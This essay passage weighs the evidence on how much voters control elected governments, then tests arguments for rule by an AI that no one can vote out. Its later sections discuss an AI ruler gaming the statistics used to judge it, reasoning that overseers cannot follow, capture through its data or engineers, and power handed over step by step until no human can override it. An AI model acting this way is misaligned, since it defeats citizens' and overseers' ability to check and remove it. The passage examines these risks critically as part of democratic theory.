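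Critics reply that the word "functioning" makes the claim hard to disprove, since any famine can be taken as proof that a democracy was not functioning. Olivier Rubin examined possible counterexamples in 2009, including the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. All three had elected governments, and people died of hunger while officials were slow to act. These disasters were much smaller than the famines in Bengal or China, so they are consistent with a weaker claim, that elected governments rarely allow hunger to kill on a vast scale. Even this is weaker evidence for the value of elections than it seems, because most democracies are too rich to be at much risk and most dictatorships have not had famines either.

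The historical evidence doesn't separate the effects of elections from those of the press. In 1943 a Calcutta newspaper, *The Statesman*, published photographs of famine victims, and relief grew in the following months although Indians could not vote the British out. An uncensored newspaper could evidently help bring some relief even without elections.

Sen and Jean Drèze also found that elections did not correct India's high ordinary death rate. It was so far above China's that about every eight years India had as many extra deaths as the Chinese famine caused. Achen and Bartels's conditions would explain this, because voters can see a famine and blame someone for it, while ordinary malnutrition kills children a few at a time, in every district and under every government.

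### Child deaths

There is far more data on child mortality than on famine. In *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (2006), Michael Ross compared countries over time and found that democracy had little or no effect on infant and child deaths. He argued that earlier studies had left out many dictatorships that performed well but kept poor data.

In *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (2012), Masayuki Kudamatsu used women's birth histories from surveys in 28 African countries to compare babies born to the same mother before and after her country became democratic. Infant deaths fell by 1.2 percentage points, about 12 per cent of the average rate. Comparing siblings removes lasting differences between families, such as where they live, but it can't show that elections caused the fall, because these countries also gained freer newspapers and legal opposition parties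 at about the same time.

Changes in who votes offer a cleaner test, because the courts and the press stay the same. Grant Miller (2008) studied the American states, which gave women the vote at different times, mostly in the early twentieth century. Local spending on public health rose soon afterwards, and child deaths fell by 8 to 15 per cent. The whole decline was in deaths from infectious diseases that better hygiene prevents.

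Thomas Fujiwara (2015) found something similar in Brazil, where voters had to write on a paper ballot and many who read poorly spoiled theirs. When electronic machines replaced the paper, valid votes rose by roughly a tenth of all votes cast, with most of the increase coming from less educated people. State governments then spent a larger share of their budgets on health care. Less educated mothers saw doctors more often during pregnancy and had fewer underweight babies, while neither outcome changed for better educated mothers.

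These voters didn't need to understand health policy, because politicians had new votes to win and a fair idea of what those voters lacked. These results are good evidence that voting itself can save lives in a country that already has the other institutions, but they don't show what elections would do without those institutions.

### Growth

There is more evidence on the economic effects, but it is less clear. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 changes to democracy and 71 away from it. Countries tend to become democratic after a dip in their economies, which distorts simple before-and-after comparisons, so the paper adjusts for each country's recent economic history. It estimates that a country that becomes democratic has an income per person about 20 per cent higher after 25 years than it would otherwise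 have had, or about 0.7 percentage points more growth a year. Two other methods gave similar estimates, including one that used the tendency of democracy to spread in waves through a region.

Later researchers have questioned this estimate. Eberhardt (2022) allowed the effect to differ between countries and got an average of 10 per cent, about half as much. A working paper summarised in The Living Library's *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth* surveyed 165 experts on why each country had become democratic. Where economic turmoil was not the reason, the change brought no extra growth. The Cato Institute's *Does Democracy Enhance Economic Growth?* argues that powerful democracies punish dictatorships with sanctions, and that democracy's growth advantage mostly vanishes or turns negative after allowing for them. If so, part of democracy's apparent benefit came from avoiding those sanctions.

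In *The Curse of Democracy*, Narita and Sudo (2021) find that the effect has reversed this century. To try to exclude any effect of growth on democracy, they predicted how democratic countries are today from five historical factors, such as how many European settlers died there and whether the law is of British origin. They estimate that a country one standard deviation more democratic, roughly the difference between Mexico and Denmark, grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly from 2001 to 2019.

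The full estimate is hard to believe. The United States and China differ by three standard deviations in democracy, so it would explain a growth gap of 6 percentage points a year, nearly all of the actual difference. China also started much poorer and had more room to catch up. Several of the historical factors pick out places where Europeans settled or spread their institutions, and many of these were already rich by 2000, so they had less room to catch up. Narita and Sudo report that allowing for starting income changes little. Using updated data, Narita's *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (2025) finds the same pattern in satellite images of lights at night, which governments can't easily fake. Narita attributes the pattern to populist and protectionist policies.

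The average effect of democracy on growth is probably not large, whether positive or negative. These studies also reveal little about the effect of elections alone, because their measures of democracy include other things. Acemoglu and his co-authors write that their measure captures a bundle of free elections, checks on the executive and wider participation, which usually improve together. Narita and Sudo's index includes freedom of expression and association. In *The Political U*, Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026) replace the usual yes-or-no measure of democracy with a finer one and find economic costs in hybrid regimes, which fall between democracy and dictatorship. If that is right, elections without the rest of the bundle may do little for growth.

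There is better evidence that democracies have fewer economic extremes. Democracy Action Lab's research review, *The Influence of Democracy on Economic Growth* (2025), concludes that democracies don't generally grow faster but that their growth is less volatile. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* similarly finds, with data on more than 180 states going back to 1789, that growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies.

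Suppose that all democracies grow by 2 per cent a year, while half of dictatorships grow by 5 per cent and half shrink by 1 per cent, so average growth is the same. After 25 years, incomes are 64 per cent higher than at the start in the democracies, more than three times as high in the lucky dictatorships and 22 per cent lower in the unlucky ones. We would expect the coin toss to narrow the range in this way, since it cuts short the best governments as well as the worst.

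But limits on a ruler's power may protect growth more than elections do. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) find in *The Personalist Penalty* that slow growth is concentrated in dictatorships where one person holds power with few constraints. By Democracy Action Lab's account, these grow about one percentage point a year more slowly than democracies. Dictatorships with strong institutions, such as an organised ruling party, grow about as fast as democracies. Bagg would answer that limits on the ruler don't last when no one outside the ruling group can enforce them. China, long the leading example of institutionalised dictatorship, abolished the limit on its president's terms in 2018.

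### Elections without the rest in Chinese villages

China has also provided one of the best tests of elections without other democratic institutions. From the 1980s the government let villagers elect the committees that ran village affairs. The villages gained no free press, independent courts or rival parties, and the Communist Party kept its own appointed secretary in each one. In *The Rise and Fall of Local Elections in China* (2022), Monica Martinez-Bravo, Gerard Padró i Miquel, Nancy Qian and Yang Yao compared villages before and after their first election, using records that span almost four decades. Because the reform reached different places in different years, they could separate its effect from nationwide changes.

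After elections, villages provided more of what residents wanted, such as public goods, and enforced unpopular policies from above less strictly. The villagers were mostly poor farmers with little schooling. But they had an advantage over voters in a national election, because people in a village can see for themselves whether anyone has repaired the irrigation channel.

Martinez-Bravo and her co-authors think this is why the government introduced the elections. It could not monitor officials in hundreds of thousands of villages, but the residents could. When regional governments later had more money and could supervise villages themselves, they took back much of the villages' autonomy, though less in remote places where supervision was still difficult. Villagers could vote out a village chief but not the officials who took the chief's powers away. Elections that a ruler grants for convenience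 can improve local government without limiting the ruler.

Elections don't always have this effect, even locally. Achen and Bartels cite research by Matthew Cleary on Mexico, where party competition grew greatly in the late twentieth century. This competition did not make town governments more responsive, and direct pressure from citizens mattered far more. One likely reason is that Mexican mayors could not then serve two terms in a row, so voters had little to threaten them with.

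### When voters do not protect elections

All of this depends on elections that can still remove the government. In *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, Przeworski makes this part of the definition of democracy. In recent decades, elected leaders have more often weakened elections step by step than cancelled them, for example by packing the courts, taking over broadcasters and rewriting electoral law. Voters could in principle stop this by voting such leaders out while elections still allow it.

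In *Democracy in America?*, Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik (2020) tested whether Americans would vote against undemocratic candidates. They showed a national sample pairs of invented candidates with different parties and policies, some of whom held an undemocratic position, such as ignoring unfavourable court rulings. Candidates with such a position lost about 12 per cent of their votes on average, but mostly in choices where voters gave up little by punishing them. In more realistic choices, where voters had to vote against their own party to punish an undemocratic candidate, only about 3.5 per cent did so. A candidate on course for 52 per cent who lost 3.5 per cent of those supporters to the opponent would still win.

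Graham and Svolik also studied a 2017 special election in Montana, which the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, won after assaulting a reporter the day before the vote. They compared votes cast on the day with postal votes, many of which had been cast before the assault. They found that voters in moderate areas punished him, but those in strongly partisan areas did not.

Some voters may not punish undemocratic behaviour because they don't recognise it as undemocratic. In survey experiments in the United States and 22 other democracies, Suthan Krishnarajan (2023, *Rationalizing Democracy*) found that people tended to regard undemocratic behaviour as democratic when it served policies they liked, and ordinary democratic behaviour as undemocratic when it served policies they disliked. Party loyalty similarly distorts what voters believe about inflation. Telling people to value democracy more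 may not help if they misjudge which behaviour is democratic.

In *Democracy Erodes from the Top*, Bartels (2023) found no broad turn against democracy in European surveys from the first two decades of this century. He argues that people in Hungary and Poland, where democracy had suffered most, voted for fairly conventional conservative parties whose leaders dismantled democratic checks once in office. On his account, the voters did not want this result, but an electorate can be content with democracy and still lose much of it.

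Voters sometimes punish politicians who reject election results or take control of the courts. Janet Malzahn and Andrew Hall found that, among Republicans running for statewide office in 2022, those who denied that their party had lost the 2020 election did about two to three percentage points worse than those who did not. That was enough to matter in Arizona, where one denier lost the race for governor by less than a point and another lost the race for attorney general by 280 votes. In Poland, the governing party lost its majority in 2023 after spending eight years bringing the courts under its control, though voters were also concerned about prices and abortion law.

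A penalty of two or three points decides an election only if the parties are closely matched. A few principled voters can therefore protect the system in the same near-ties that Achen and Bartels compare to coin tosses, but not where one party is far ahead. In 2010 the Hungarian party Fidesz won 53 per cent of the vote and just over two thirds of the seats, which it used to pass a new constitution and new electoral rules. In 2014 it kept its two-thirds majority with about 45 per cent of the vote.

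## Does weak electoral control bring elected states close to an AI ruler that no one can vote out?

Some people draw a more radical conclusion than Achen and Bartels do from findings like theirs:

1. An elected state has a better claim to rule than an unaccountable ruler because voters control it.
2. Voters barely control elected states.
3. Elected states therefore have only a slightly better claim to rule than an unaccountable ruler, such as an AI that no one can vote out.

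If the AI also governed well, the small remaining advantage of elections might not seem worth keeping. The closest published arguments come from philosophers, and most do not go that far.

### Guerrero, Landru and the algocrat

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero argued in 2014 that choosing lawmakers by lottery would be better than electing them. In *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures* (2021), he presents the case against elections as a dilemma. If officials closely follow what voters want, people who know little about policy are steering the government. If they don't, voters are probably failing to watch them, and rich and powerful people will use the officials for their own ends, which he calls capture.

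Guerrero thinks several kinds of voter ignorance can each defeat accountability, because the power to vote officials out does little for people who can't judge them. Suppose a representative votes for a subsidy to farmers. A voter may not know about the vote, or may know nothing about farm policy. Even a voter who knows about both may be unable to tell whether the subsidy is good for the country or for his or her own family.

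Guerrero wants to replace politicians with ordinary people. Each area of policy would have its own legislature of about 300 citizens, chosen by lot for three years. In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) argues that Guerrero's reasoning could also favour an AI. He imagines "Landru", named after a computer in *Star Trek*, which designs laws using data on the whole population's wishes. Its proposals are so good that politicians begin to adopt them unchanged. One politician then ignores its advice, with bad results, and a referendum hands all policy decisions to Landru.

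Landru could react to a change in opinion on any day of the year and give everyone's views equal weight. Slater also stipulates that its laws are good. If responsiveness and good government were all that mattered, we ought to let Landru govern. Slater notes that Guerrero doesn't claim they are all that matters. Slater doesn't think so either, and uses Landru to argue that something important would be missing under its rule.

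In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", an AI ruler that reads everything humans have digitized, then acts on its own judgement of justice and the common good. It need not follow the public's wishes. He uses it to challenge instrumentalists, who value democracy only for its results, such as peace, prosperity and respect for rights. He argues that if engineers could overcome AI's present faults, such as bias and vulnerability to hacking, a consistent instrumentalist would have to accept a moral duty to hand government to the algocrat. Lechterman takes this as a reason to look for better foundations for democracy.

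Slater and Lechterman both ask what would follow if an AI governed very well. Neither argues that voters' weak control makes an elected state much like an AI that might govern badly, so that claim needs separate support.

### Responsiveness without control

People who say that voters control a state may mean electoral control or only responsiveness. *The Two Cultures of Democratic Theory* (2015) points out that empirical political scientists, especially those who study American politics, often treat responsiveness as the key sign of a good democracy. They cite "democratic theory" in support, although political theorists judge democracies by very different standards.

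Landru would be highly responsive, because it adjusts policy whenever its surveys change. But citizens would have no electoral control over it, since nothing would oblige it to keep doing so. Someone who cares only about responsiveness has reason to prefer Landru to any election, however sensible the voters, so the research on sharks and droughts hardly matters to them. Landru's responsiveness gives no such reason to someone who cares about control. If we mark elected states down for weak control but credit the AI for responsiveness, we make the case for AI rule look better than it should.

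*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that a government that learned the public's wishes from AI summaries should still hold votes, because people cannot give informed consent to a process they don't understand, citizens should share control equally, and they need someone to hold responsible when they contest a decision. It grants that good results and a match between policy and the public's wishes also have some value.

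### Little control compared with none

Elections may make a large difference even if voters have little control, because the benefits of control may not rise in proportion to its amount. Suppose we could measure the harm a government does on a scale from 0 to 100, and inattentive voters notice only harm above 30. Elected governments would then feel free to do anything up to 30. A researcher comparing these governments would find that voters had almost no effect on what they did, because every government in the study would fall within the range that voters ignore. Yet voters would have prevented all harm above 30, where the worst unelected rulers operate.

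Real voters are less reliable than this, but the example shows how elections can give voters only weak control over ordinary policy and still bring a large overall benefit. The evidence on famine also supports this, although it can't separate the effect of elections from that of a free press.

Voters also have some control over ordinary policy, as the studies of Brazilian mayors and of women's suffrage showed. A ruler whom no one can remove faces no electoral pressure. On some measures, weak control is closer to none than to full control, but an incentive that cuts theft by a quarter is worth having.

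### A real government against an imagined AI

Slater stipulates that Landru makes ethical decisions and has no desire to dominate humanity. This is a reasonable way to test whether we care only about good results. But it would be a mistake to use the same stipulation to compare existing governments with an AI that someone might actually build, because if we can imagine a faultless AI, we can also imagine well-informed voters and honest officials, who would govern well too.

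Public bodies have had trouble with systems much simpler than an AI ruler. *Algorithmic Rule* (Vinge and Fjaestad, 2025) includes the case of Gothenburg in Sweden, where a badly coded algorithm assigned children to schools using straight-line distances, although a river divides the city. *The contractual vacuum*, a study of how governments buy AI, describes a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that a court in The Hague found unlawful because it intruded on private life without enough transparency. These systems were crude, so their failures are poor evidence of how well a far more capable AI would govern, but better evidence of how officials behave when they install a system that the public can't inspect. In both places, though, people could take the government to court.

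Guerrero's own argument about capture also counts against Landru. He thinks a legislature chosen by lot would be hard to capture because each member has little power and soon leaves. Someone who wanted to control a body of 300 people would have to win over 151 of them, and would lose about a third of those after a year as new members replaced them. They would also control only one area of policy. By Guerrero's reasoning, Landru would be the most attractive target for capture, because whoever controlled it would control every area of policy at once for as long as the secret lasted.

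Machines are hard to bribe, as Lechterman observes, but the engineers who train them, the firms that maintain them and the people who supply their data are not. Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, expect that if an AI system settled high-stakes political questions, people would try to steer it with inputs designed to make it misbehave. Defenders of AI rule therefore also have to assume that nobody can capture the AI.

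The evidence that elected officials are captured is also weaker than when Guerrero wrote. He relied partly on Gilens's work, which Enns's reanalysis has since undermined.

### What an average leaves out

An AI ruler could be better than elected governments on average and still be a bad bet. Suppose elected governments score 50 a year on some measure of how well people live, while an AI ruler has a 90 per cent chance of scoring 70 a year and a 10 per cent chance of a disastrous −50. The AI's average is 58 (0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 50), but if it rules for a century, there is a one in ten chance of a hundred years of disaster.

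If people could recognise a disastrous AI after four years and go back to elected government, the average would rise to about 68. In this example, being able to end a disaster adds about 10 points a year, more than the 8 points that the AI gained over elected government.

Elections are one protection against a disastrous ruler. Another is that human rulers need other people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that liberal states depend on such resistance inside government, where officials with different views and incentives "fight things out". The American founders took this resistance for granted because they assumed that humans would staff every institution. A state that replaced its officials with a single AI system would lose this protection as well as elections. An AI might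 also refuse an evil order, but if the AI gives the orders, there may be nobody left to refuse them.

### If legitimacy requires a minimum of control

A state's legitimacy may depend on voters having some minimum amount of control, rather than rising steadily with it. Suppose we could score electoral control from 0 to 100, and that elected states score 20 while an AI ruler scores 0. If legitimacy requires a score of 10, elected states have it and the AI doesn't, so a small difference in control determines which of them has the right to rule. If legitimacy requires 40, neither has it.

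The realists' evidence might support the view that existing states lack the right to rule. But it wouldn't show that an AI has that right, just as proving that one person doesn't own a house doesn't prove that a particular other person does.

Weak control can equally be a reason to strengthen elections. Guerrero himself suggests that voters might elect a separate legislature for each subject, so they could concentrate on the issues that matter most to them. He would also bar companies from rewarding lottery-chosen lawmakers with lucrative jobs after they leave, and Boston Review's *Lottocracy* asks why such rules couldn't work for elected lawmakers. Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, would have randomly chosen citizens watch for capture by elites rather than write laws.

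These repairs might fail, since most trials that gave voters more information about their politicians changed few votes. But defenders of AI rule would have to show both that no practical repair works and that an AI would do better. They have much less evidence for the second claim than critics of elections have for their criticisms.

### Authorisation

Some reasons for preferring elections would remain even if an AI produced better results. Slater's reason is authorisation. An employer whose assistant orders new furniture without asking can reasonably object that it wasn't the assistant's decision, even if the employer would have chosen exactly the same furniture. Slater thinks citizens would have a similar complaint about Landru. On the view of autonomy he favours, people must decide what is valuable and be responsible for the shape of their own lives, and something similar holds for a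 nation. Good laws that citizens had no part in making would not be their own achievement.

But the citizens in Slater's story did vote to hand power to Landru. Slater replies that autonomy depends on how a life goes over a long period, so one decision isn't enough. He considers an "approval election" every fifty years on whether to keep Landru, but holds that authorisation must be more regular than an occasional vote. Someone aged 17 at one such election would be 67 at the next.

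The realists' findings are a bigger problem for this argument. Slater says people can't authorise a decision if they are completely ignorant of it and of the reasons for it. Many voters know little about the policies of the government they elect, so by this standard existing elections authorise policy poorly. Slater could answer that voters authorise people more than policies, much as a patient can choose a surgeon without understanding the operation. That seems right for choosing a government, but it weakens his objection to an AI that citizens have chosen and can dismiss.

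Guerrero also replies that one vote almost never decides an election, whereas under his system of lotteries a person would have about a 12 per cent chance of serving in a legislature during their life. In *Lottocracy*, a review of Guerrero's 2024 book, Greene (2026) thinks that Guerrero treats the uses of a vote too separately. A vote for a small party can express discontent and also push a larger party to change its platform, even when it doesn't decide who wins. In *Random Selection, Democracy and Citizen Expertise*, Lever (2023) adds that elections let people decide together who sits in the legislature and guarantee every citizen a political role without requiring a political career.

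The value of authorisation is harder to settle. Lechterman discusses a related idea, that people would feel alienated from a world their own choices hadn't made, and thinks many would accept this in exchange for a dramatic reduction in injustice. That is a fair challenge, because if Landru really would save the lives of many thousands of children each year, having made the laws ourselves would be a weak reason to refuse its rule. Authorisation matters most when the AI's advantage is modest or uncertain.

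### Equal standing

Another argument is that elections treat citizens as equals. Lazar and Manuali accept that some people will always have more power than others, since governments need presidents and ministers. They argue that elections still affirm everyone's equal standing, because each citizen has an equal right to contribute to the process that controls those officials.

Landa and Pevnick (2019) quote the philosopher David Estlund's objection that giving power only to the knowledgeable leaves some people "formally and permanently subjected to the rule of certain others". Under majority rule, people who lose one vote are subject to the majority on that decision and may win the next.

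Lechterman doubts that this excludes an AI. Rule by a dictator or by the rich implies that some members of society are wiser or matter more than others. An AI ruler isn't a member of society and doesn't expect privileges. Every citizen would be equally powerless under it, and nobody would need to feel inferior to a neighbour.

He has a point, but only if no people hold power through the AI. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that the people who design, deploy and use automated systems have power over the people those systems affect, and that this power needs justifying. Somebody would have to decide what the algocrat learns from, how it weighs liberty against welfare and who may update it. If those people keep control, they rule over everyone else, which is the inequality Estlund describes. If they give up control, their initial choices bind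 later generations who had no say in them. Constitutions also bind later generations, but people can amend them.

The realists could object that equal standing is a fiction in existing democracies, where rich donors have far more influence than cleaners. They may well be right about influence, but formal equality still matters because people without an equal vote can lose influence they would otherwise have, as the effect of Brazil's electronic voting machines on health spending showed.

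### Rulers whom nobody can follow

Many people's first objection to AI rule is that we wouldn't understand the AI's decisions. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher argues that governments' growing reliance on algorithms may threaten the legitimacy of their decisions because the algorithms are opaque. But Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of what rulers owe the public. An official who hides the reasons for a decision may be failing in a duty to the person it affects, but an algorithm doesn't seem to have such duties, so the standards we use to condemn secretive officials apply less strongly to it.

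Volkov says that critics of AI rule need a better explanation of why it is illegitimate, though he does not conclude that it is legitimate. When humans install the system, critics can point to those humans' duties, which remain even if the algorithm has none. A minister who owes a family reasons for refusing their benefits still owes those reasons when a machine makes the decision. Volkov's argument is therefore strongest against critics of an AI that rules entirely by itself.

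Rost (2026) distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime, as long as it didn't determine the sentence. Nobody outside the company that made COMPAS could check how it worked, because the company claimed trade secrecy. The company could have ended this opacity by publishing the method. A superintelligent AI's reasoning might be incomprehensible to any human even if we could see all of it.

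Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Most voters can't follow a central bank's interest rate decisions, but legislators with their own economists can check whether inflation is on target. They can also question or replace the bank's leaders, even if the bank explains itself badly. With an AI far more capable than any human, all these checks would fail together, because they would all depend on an ability to evaluate it that nobody has.

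Suppose, for illustration, that a government has three independent checks, and each misses a serious abuse 30 per cent of the time. All three would miss it only about 3 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they all depended on the same judgement, they would miss it 30 per cent of the time, and adding a fourth check of the same kind wouldn't help.

A defender of AI rule might say we could judge the AI by its results rather than its reasoning. Rost thinks this is the best defence, but doubts that it would work. The AI's decisions might have such wide effects that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it. It could also predict which statistics people would use to judge it and act to improve those. Perhaps only the AI could tell whether the statistics still measured what people care about.

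This seems too pessimistic about the worst harms, since people don't need economics to know that they are hungry or that the police have taken their neighbour. It is more convincing about slow or hidden harms, which voters already judge badly. A ruler that could time economic booms for election years, which presidents mostly can't do, could easily please voters who remember only the last year.

Rost's tests come from democratic theory, so perhaps an AI was bound to fail them. He replies that they aren't rigged, because existing unelected bodies get mixed results. Central banks largely pass on accountability, while emergency powers do less well on whether anyone can reverse them. This only partly answers the objection, because someone who cares only about results can still reject tests that require citizens to understand or contest decisions. But that person still needs to check the results,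 and Rost's doubts about checking apply there too. They apply even if the AI is trying to do its job, as Rost assumes from the start.

### If citizens could vote the AI out

An AI ruler that citizens could regularly and peacefully remove would be accountable, so most objections about control would no longer apply. It would be more like an elected official with unusual abilities. Slater's objection would also largely disappear if votes were frequent and the AI could explain its policies in terms that at least some people could understand and pass on to others.

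How much citizens would gain from the vote depends on how well they judge the AI. The table continues the earlier example, in which elected governments score 50, a good AI scores 70 and a disastrous one scores −50, with a one in ten chance of disaster. Elections take place every four years, and a country that removes its AI returns to elected government for the rest of the century.

| Voters' power over the AI | Average years a good AI rules | Average years a disastrous AI rules | Average score over the century |
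|---|---|---|---|
| They cannot remove it | 100 | 100 | 58 |
| They remove it only if it is disastrous, at the first election | 100 | 4 | 68 |
| They remove a disastrous AI at half of elections and a good one at 1 in 20 | 58 | 8 | 60 |
| They toss a coin at each election | 8 | 8 | 51 |

The last row supports the realists. If voters judged no better than a coin toss, they would soon throw out a good AI, and the country would do worse on average than if it could never remove the AI. But if the chance of disaster were above one in six, even such voters would be better off able to remove the AI, and nobody can estimate that chance with any confidence. The average also lets prosperity in nine cases make up for a hundred years of disaster in the tenth, and many people would accept a lower average to avoid that disaster.

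A legal right to remove an AI ruler might not be much use in practice. Rost considers an AI with limited powers, a human override and regular votes on whether to renew it. He warns that its success would tempt legislatures to hand it one area after another, each time by a proper vote, and that an override does little good if nobody is able to use it. After thirty years of AI government, a country might have few people left who knew how to run a health service or a treasury, and voters would then have to choose between keeping the AI and chaos.

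Dismissing an AI ruler would also take an organised opposition. Greene draws on John Stuart Mill, who wanted a legislature to give opponents of the prevailing view a place to gather and push back. She worries that Guerrero's lotteries would leave mass movements with no such place. An AI ruler would create the same problem unless rival parties, or rival AIs with different aims, kept working in public throughout its term. Somebody other than the ruling AI would also have to count the votes and control the police.

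*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that democracy can't control AI in a capitalist society. On this view, the democratic state has always shielded economic power from voters, so they can't expect to control the companies that build AI. This goes too far, because elected governments have broken up monopolies and banned child labour, even though voters' influence over business has limits. Even if the paper were right, that would be a reason to keep AI out of government, since an AI that voters can't control through the law would be no easier to control once it made the law.

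### What people tell pollsters, and what governments have done

Many people have said they are open to some AI rule. Lechterman reports a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain in which 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did over 75 per cent of respondents in China, 40 per cent in the United States and 31 per cent in Britain. Replacing some politicians is a much smaller step than handing over the government, and some respondents may have been expressing their dislike of politicians. The survey also came before the release of ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to opinion now.

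Respondents were warier in more recent American polls that asked about AI itself. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that 64 per cent held that view in October. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Someone might hold these views and still prefer a well-tested AI to their member of Congress, so the polls don't contradict the earlier survey.

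Surveys measure acceptance, which Stone and Mittelstadt warn against confusing with legitimacy. Enron and Volkswagen had good reputations until their misconduct came out. People also tend to stop questioning a system once it is part of daily life, so approval of an AI ruler might rise because it had ruled for a long time. Even a large majority in favour would not show that the AI had a right to rule those who disagreed.

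By late 2026, governments were using algorithms in areas such as welfare and school admissions, and Albania's prime minister had given an AI system the title of minister. But public authorities generally remained legally responsible for decisions.
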